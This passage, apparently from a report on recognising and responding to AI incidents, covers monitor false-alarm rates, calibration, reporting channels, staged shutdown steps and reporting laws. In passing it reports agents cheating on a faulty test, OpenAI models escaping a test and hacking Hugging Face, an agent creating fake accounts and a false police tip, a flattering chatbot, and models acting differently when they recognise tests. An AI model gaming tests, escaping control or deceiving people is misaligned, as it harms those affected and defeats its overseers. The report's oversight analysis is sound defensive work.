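It is unclear how common such outbreaks are outside the laboratory. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. All the agents in the networks used the same OpenAI model, and none cheated on a second problem. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 always followed the rule. Copying doesn't explain all the cheating, because some agents cheated after seeing only honest neighbours fail.

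### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alerts if incidents are rare. Suppose an incident occurs in one of every 1,000 hours, and a monitor that checks hourly raises an alert in 90% of hours with an incident and 1% of hours without one. Over 1,000 hours, it raises on average 0.9 real alerts and about ten false ones, so only about 8% of its alerts are real.

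Catching every incident would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins. It concluded that the false alarm rate, rather than the share of break-ins detected, limits such a system.

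A simple second check can greatly increase the share of alerts that are real. If it confirms 90% of the real alerts and only 5% of the false ones, about 0.8 real alerts and 0.5 false ones remain, so 62% are real. However, the company now misses 19% of incidents instead of 10%. The second check also needs to use different evidence from the first. If both used the same metric, the second might confirm half of the false alerts, and then only 14% of the remaining alerts would be real.

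Dubey tested a check of this kind on agents asked to report a total. A short program recalculates the total from the data the agent received, without using another AI model. It caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 sound runs. The statistical monitor caught 54% of the same failures, with a false alarm rate of 17%. In a later set of runs, the check caught 54% of failures and raised no false alarms in 64 sound runs.

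Even so, a check that raised no false alarms in 127 runs could have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.4%. At that rate, if only one run in 1,000 failed, most alerts from the check used alone would be false. The check also works only for tasks whose answers a program can recalculate.

Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms, much as a second check does. A monitor that is wrong in 1% of hours gives a false alarm about every 100 hours. A CUSUM set to give one false alarm per 10,000 hours takes longer to respond, but if it eventually catches an incident every 1,000 hours, it will raise ten real alarms for each false one. If incidents occur only once every 10,000 hours, half its alarms will be false.

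OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents shows how low the false alarm rate has to be. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the company monitored tens of millions of records of the agents' work over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, and none triggered the highest level. At a false alarm rate of 1%, ten million records would have produced 100,000 alerts.

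Many of the 1,000 came from staff deliberately testing the system, so the total is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave on their own. OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. This is encouraging, but the comparison can't detect problems that both the monitor and the employees missed.

### Monitoring deployed language models

Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that developers should use these methods on models already in service. They could track how often a model refuses requests or makes things up, how well its confidence matches its accuracy, or its error rate for a particular group of users. Xie warns that successive readings are not independent, because users adapt what they write to the model's earlier answers. A threshold calculated for independent readings may therefore give far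 more false alarms than intended.

Customers can also look for changes that a provider has not announced. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this as comparing the same service at two different times while keeping false alarms, missed changes and cost low.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap method that asks a model for a single token and records the probabilities the model gives. The researchers checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and detected 37 changes. They reported a change only if their measure was at least 12 standard deviations above its running average and passed a fixed minimum.

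Such a strict rule makes sense with more than half a million checks. Even if the measure had followed a bell curve, a limit of three standard deviations would have produced about 700 false alarms. The method costs about 14 cents a year in tokens, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. However, it detects only that a model has changed, not whether its answers have become worse.

Measuring quality usually requires people to judge answers, which is slow and expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests a method for cases where few human judgments are available. In one test on a question-answering model, the risk of error passed the permitted limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at around step 500, and an older method did so at around step 530. The new method's false alarm rate stayed below its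 target of 15%. Part of the delay was probably unavoidable, because the questions changed gradually. At step 280 the risk was only just above the limit, and Lorden's formula implies a long delay for such a small change.

Short tasks leave even less time to collect evidence. In one public collection of agent records that Dubey examined, 61% of failures ended within three steps of the first mistake. Dubey's main monitor, which adds up evidence over time, detected none of these but caught 51% of failures that lasted at least nine more steps.

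Thresholds also don't transfer reliably between models. Dubey set up a monitor on one model and used it on another doing the same tasks, where it raised false alarms in 75% of normal runs and ranked failures little better than chance. It worked well again after recalibration on the new model. A company that updates its models often therefore has to collect normal runs of each new version before it can recognize abnormal ones. If the update itself is faulty, the company may calibrate its monitor to treat the fault as normal.

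## Design lessons for AI monitoring

A company can avoid calibrating its monitors to a faulty update by writing down beforehand what each metric should be if the update works.

### Write expected values down before a release

On Brexit night, analysts could learn something from a single area's result because Hanretty had published an expected figure for it. An AI company could prepare a similar table before each update, with one row for each stream, such as a language, a chip type or a kind of task. Each row would give expected ranges for measures like the share of answers users approve or the share of requests the model refuses.

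The ranges need upper limits too. In the earlier business-plan example, the honest chatbot got 68% approval and the flattering one got 80%. If staff had written down a range of 65% to 71%, they would have investigated the 80% reading instead of taking it as good news.

The main drawback is false alarms. A table with five measures for each of 100 streams has 500 ranges. If each range includes 95% of normal readings, about 25 readings will fall outside by chance at every check. Automatic alerts therefore need wider ranges, which will miss some smaller faults.

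The expected values can also be wrong, as VNS's baseline for Florida was. Running the model with two different past elections as baselines would have shown analysts that its result depended on which election they used.

### Show the age and coverage of every input

At one point in August 2015, about a third of the S&P 500 index by weight was still based on Friday's prices, and the published level did not show this. A monitoring dashboard should show, beside each figure, the time of its oldest input and the share of traffic it covers. If a server pool stops sending data, the dashboard should leave a gap instead of repeating the last good value, because the fault that stopped the data may also be damaging the AI's answers.

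Coverage, the fraction of requests that have reported, limits what a measured failure rate can rule out. If coverage is c and a fraction f of the reported requests failed, the true failure rate is between cf and cf + (1 − c). With 90% coverage and a reported failure rate of 1%, the true rate is between 0.9% and 10.9%. The upper figure assumes that every missing request failed, which is unlikely on a normal day but happens if one server pool breaks and stops reporting.

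These bounds are useless for measures that depend on human graders, who may read one answer in 10,000. For those measures, it matters more whether the sample was random. A coverage figure also requires a complete list of what should be reporting, because a percentage calculated from an incomplete list, like the one in Anthropic's first search for break-ins, would not show what the list omits.

### Trace agreeing indicators back to their sources

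Indicators can agree because they share a source, as the television networks' calls did in Florida. Staff can list the logs, graders and users behind each indicator to spot such cases, then count indicators with the same source as one.

They can check the list by corrupting one source in a copy of the system and watching which indicators change. If the approval rate, the satisfaction score and the forecast of cancelled subscriptions all change, their agreement on an ordinary day adds little evidence beyond what any one of them provides.

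A separate source of judgement is expensive. Having people grade 500 conversations a day, at ten minutes each, takes about 83 hours of work, or roughly ten full-time staff. Separate sources can also inherit the same error from data they both rely on, as when the AP's own count in Florida included the mistake from Volusia County. A company may have to reserve independent checks for the few measures where a mistake would do the most harm.

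### Watch streams as well as totals

A company needs to monitor separate streams of traffic as well as the total to catch faults as concentrated as Anthropic's routing error of August 2025. Choosing how to divide the traffic is harder, but past faults suggest dividing it according to how engineers build and change the service. The Claude faults of 2025 depended on server pools and chip types, one of the Claude Code bugs appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and all four known break-ins happened in tests from one supplier. Dividing the traffic by country would probably have spread each of these faults thinly across all the streams.

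Monitoring every combination of three chip types, ten languages, five models and four access routes requires 600 streams. If one stream collects 50 ratings a day and normally gets 80% approval, chance alone moves its daily approval rate by about 5.7 points, so a five-point drop takes many days to confirm. Monitoring each chip type, language, model and route separately requires only 22 streams, but the effect of a fault in one model on one chip type is then averaged with ratings from unaffected traffic.

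### Let one credible report open an investigation

In AISI's July test, a software maintainer rejected the agent's malicious code without knowing who was behind it. A company could make its agents traceable by attaching a contact address and a run number to everything they send. The network or the testing software should add this label, because an agent that invents identities could also leave it out. If the false tip had carried this label, an officer who became suspicious could have contacted Anthropic the next morning.

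A report is credible enough to investigate if it gives staff something to look up, such as a conversation or run number, and describes an event that would be unlikely if the system were working properly. One named employee should then have to answer it by a set time. The report should not be enough on its own to withdraw a model, because a prankster could then shut down the service with one message. Vaguer remarks are worth keeping in a shared log, where a release manager can see whether several testers have separately reported similar unease.

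Reading a thousand reports a day, at ten minutes each, would occupy about 21 staff. Software can sort the reports first, but it may discard an important one, as the Philadelphia police's spam filter did with the false tip.

Employees also need a way to report dangers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of the most computationally intensive models. If their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, they must let employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents report dangers anonymously, and must update them monthly on the investigation. Monthly updates are slow for a fast-moving incident, and other employees are not covered. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the law does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation, and that the reported dangers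 must threaten at least fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. A company that wants to hear about smaller problems early needs a broader channel than the law requires.

### Keep the monitor independent of the service

On 28 February 2017, an Amazon employee mistyped a command and removed too many servers from S3, a storage service that many websites and other Amazon services depend on. The times below are Pacific and come from Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*.

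| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:37 a.m. | The employee enters the command |
| 11:37 a.m. | Amazon can again update the status of individual services on its status page |
| 12:26 p.m. | S3 starts to handle some requests to read, list and delete files |
| 1:18 p.m. | Those requests work normally |
| 1:54 p.m. | S3 works normally |

For the first two hours of the failure, Amazon could not update the status beside each service because the tool for editing it relied on S3. Staff posted updates on Twitter and in a text banner on the status page instead. A customer who looked only at the individual statuses would have seen information from before the failure.

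Outside monitoring was much faster. *AWS S3 Outage Likely Caused by Internal Network Issue*, by the network monitoring company ThousandEyes, dates the complete outage from 9:40, three minutes after the command. The cause suggested in the title was wrong. The article also lists Down Detector, a website that collects users' outage reports, among the services disrupted, so an outside source may still depend on the system it monitors.

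Amazon changed the editing tool to run across several regions. An AI company could look for similar weaknesses by switching off a model in a drill and checking which monitors, alerts and controls still work. An agent should also have no access to its own logs or to the mechanism that stops it.

If a company monitors a new model by having it grade its own answers, one flaw in training could affect both the answers and the grades. An older model, or another company's, is less likely to share the flaw but may be a weaker judge, as Opus 4.6 was in Anthropic's test of AI code review. A company can use two graders and have people read the cases where the graders disagree, but this roughly doubles the cost.

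### Act before the cause is known

The trading pause of 2010 and AISI's shutdown of its test both came long before anyone could explain what had gone wrong. Staff can act this quickly if the company has already decided who may do what. One possible scheme looks like this:

| Step | Evidence required | Who may act | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow a rollout: keep the new version at its current share of users | An alert on one stream, or one credible report | Any engineer on duty | Within four hours |
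| Restrict a tool: for example, make a person approve each deletion | Two signals from different sources, or one confirmed harmful action | Any engineer on duty | Within 12 hours |
| Pause: stop one kind of task | Repeated harm, or one action that could have severe consequences | The incident lead on duty | Within two hours |
| Withdraw: return users to the previous version | Evidence that the new version is at fault, or harm that continues despite smaller steps | A named executive or deputy | Before any new release |

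The required evidence rises with the cost of the step. If p is the chance that a fault is real, B is the loss a step would prevent if it is, and C is the cost of the step, then acting is worthwhile when

p > C/B.

Suppose a fault would cause $100,000 of damage. Delaying a rollout for an afternoon costs $2,000, so it is justified if the chance of a fault is at least 2%. Withdrawing the model costs $60,000, so it is justified only if the chance is at least 60%. If the possible damage is $10 million, a 0.6% chance is enough to justify withdrawal, so a single dangerous action can be sufficient evidence to withdraw the model.

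This also shows the weakness of having only an emergency shutdown. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said in September that the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Such a switch could be valuable in an extreme case, but if it were the only option, staff in the $100,000 example would have to wait until they were 60% sure before acting.

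Steps that look reversible, such as pausing an AI service, can still do damage. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a customer's files may leave the files split between two places. When CME paused sterling futures in 2016, it took away a price that currency dealers were using. Other businesses may depend on an AI service in the same way, so the company running it should tell them about a pause. The company should also write the rules for restarting along with the rules for stopping, since poor restarting rules probably caused many of the repeated pauses of August 2015.

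Emergency controls need limits. The S3 outage began while an authorised employee was following an established procedure. Amazon then changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and blocked it from taking any part of the system below its minimum capacity.

Quick action can also destroy evidence, so staff should save a copy of the model, its settings and its logs before changing anything. During an investigation of a serious incident, European law will require a provider to inform the authorities before altering a high-risk AI system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

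### One fault under two designs

In this invented case, an AI assistant makes 10,000 clinic appointments an hour, day and night. Clinic staff check each booking within the hour and normally correct 2% of them. On Tuesday at 9:00 a.m., the company starts releasing an update that misreads dates in Portuguese, taking 05/12 to mean 12 May instead of 5 December. Portuguese bookings are 1% of the total, and the new version gets 40% of them wrong.

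The first design raises an alert when the overall correction rate, averaged over 24 hours, reaches 2.2%. The second monitors the new version separately in each language and raises an alert if clinics correct at least three of ten bookings in an hour. Under both designs, the new version is scheduled to handle 10% of bookings from 9:00 a.m., half from 1:00 p.m. and all from 5:00 p.m.

| Time | Waiting for the overall rate | Watching each language |
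|---|---|---|
| 9:00 a.m. | Release starts | Release starts |
| 10:00 a.m. | Four wrong bookings vanish among about 200 normal corrections | Alert: clinics have corrected four of ten Portuguese bookings, and the engineer on duty holds the release at 10% |
| 10:20 a.m. | A receptionist in Porto reports a wrong date, and the message joins a queue | The same report, with a booking number, reaches the engineer |
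| 10:40 a.m. | No change | With two separate signals, the engineer makes a person approve every Portuguese booking |
| Noon | No change | Staff confirm that the update is at fault, and an executive withdraws it for Portuguese |
| 1:00 p.m. | New version handles half of bookings | Engineers look for the cause |
| 5:00 p.m. | New version handles all bookings | Engineers test a correction |
| 3:15 a.m. | The average reaches 2.2%, after about 500 wrong bookings | No further wrong bookings from this fault |
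| 8:00 a.m. | Staff trace the problem to Portuguese and withdraw the update, after about 700 wrong bookings | Total remains about seven |

The second design is faster but raises more false alarms. A week later, clinics correct three of the first ten Danish bookings made by another update. The engineer holds the release at 10:00 a.m., and colleagues find that the three patients had changed their minds. Clinics correct only one of the next 30 bookings, so the release resumes at 1:00 p.m. The company has lost three hours and some staff time to an alert that the first design would not have raised.

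With 40 languages of this size, about one release in seven would have such a false alarm in its first four hours. That is tolerable if the response is a short delay, but not if each alert withdraws the update everywhere.

The example favours the second design because the fault is concentrated in one language and clinics correct errors within the hour. If nobody noticed a wrong date until the patient arrived months later, neither monitor would help, and the receptionist's report might be the only early evidence.

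### Why legal deadlines do not solve recognition

Most legal deadlines for reporting AI incidents start when the company learns of the incident, so they don't limit delays like the one before Anthropic discovered the false police tip. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026, based on the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

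| Law | What starts the clock | Time to report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days; ten after a death; two for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Formally applies since 2 August 2026, but the main rules on high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
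| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours; 24 hours after discovering an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

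Article 73 covers only high-risk AI systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for those systems in July, so the article probably has little to apply to until they begin. Some providers that build both the system and the general-purpose model beneath it will report to the EU's AI Office instead of national authorities. Article 73 lets companies send an incomplete first report, so they can warn officials before they finish diagnosing the problem.

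New York's wording is the hardest to evade. If the reporting period started only when a company formally determined that an incident had occurred, the company could gain time by delaying that determination. Under the RAISE Act, the period also starts once the company has learned facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred. But nobody learns those facts if the transcript goes unread. Such rules could even discourage a company from looking, because finding more would oblige it to report more.

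Other parts of these laws deal more directly with recognising incidents. Article 72 of the EU Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. The European Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on providers' monitoring plans. In California and New York, large developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they identify critical safety incidents, with fines for breaking it. Neither state's law sets a maximum detection delay.

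Both states also define an incident narrowly. It must involve death or injury from loss of control or from misuse of a model's stolen or altered weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one event. The false police tip would not qualify. The fake accounts in AISI's test probably would not either, since nobody was hurt and the agent was deceiving outsiders rather than its developer.

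### Proposals for faster reporting

OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53, California's AI safety law, did not cover the hack, and its author, Scott Wiener, called that a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August 2026 to strengthen it. A wider definition of an incident would bring more incidents to officials' attention, but only after a company had noticed them.

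Other companies may learn little from the reports. CalMatters (2025) noted that the public cannot obtain them through records requests. California will publish anonymised summaries once a year from 2027, and New York from 2028. A yearly summary of combined incidents is itself a slow aggregate signal. An incident that officials review in February might not appear in it until the following January.

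Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This could help officials connect similar incidents in different states. Illinois has also enacted incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so there will be more reports to compare. The European Commission wants its reporting rules to fit with an international framework from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and has asked for comments on a standard reporting form (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*).

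California and New York require incident reports to give the date of the incident, but their lists of required contents do not include the date of its first trace or of its discovery. Adding those two dates would let officials compare detection delays across companies. New York could probably add them without new legislation, because the RAISE Act lets the state's AI office consider further reporting requirements. The office is still new, having announced its first full-time hire in September, and it had opened registration for large developers by mid-November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

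### Where the comparison with markets fails

A market produces a price continuously, and anyone who thinks it is wrong can profit by correcting it. An AI service has no equivalent figure. User ratings measure approval and tests measure performance on chosen tasks, but nobody profits from making these measures more accurate. A company can pay people to report faults, but its staff then have to judge each report. Analysts can score election forecasts against the official count, but nobody publishes a complete count of a model's harmful actions.

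Serious AI incidents are also too rare to calibrate a monitor the way researchers calibrate prices. Le had hundreds of millions of trades to study, while Anthropic's widest search found only four break-ins. Staff can partly make up for this by planting known faults and counting how many the monitor catches. A monitor that catches all 20 of 20 planted faults could still miss up to about 14% of similar ones. These tests also cover only the kinds of fault staff thought to plant.

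AI companies can rerun an event with one thing changed, an advantage over traders, who cannot rerun an election night. Engineers can send the same questions to the old and new versions of a model and compare the answers one by one. This works less well for agents because repeating their actions on real websites could repeat the harm, so investigators have to use simulated copies, as AISI did.

A model may behave differently if it recognises a simulation. Election nights have no close parallel, because observing the count doesn't change the votes. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in one of every 1,000 real tasks, but in only one of every 10,000 that it believes are tests. After 100,000 such tests, staff would see about ten harmful actions and estimate the rate at one in 10,000. A million tests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be a tenth of the true rate. Reading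 transcripts of ordinary work avoids this bias, but it reduces users' privacy and finds harmful actions only after the model has taken them.
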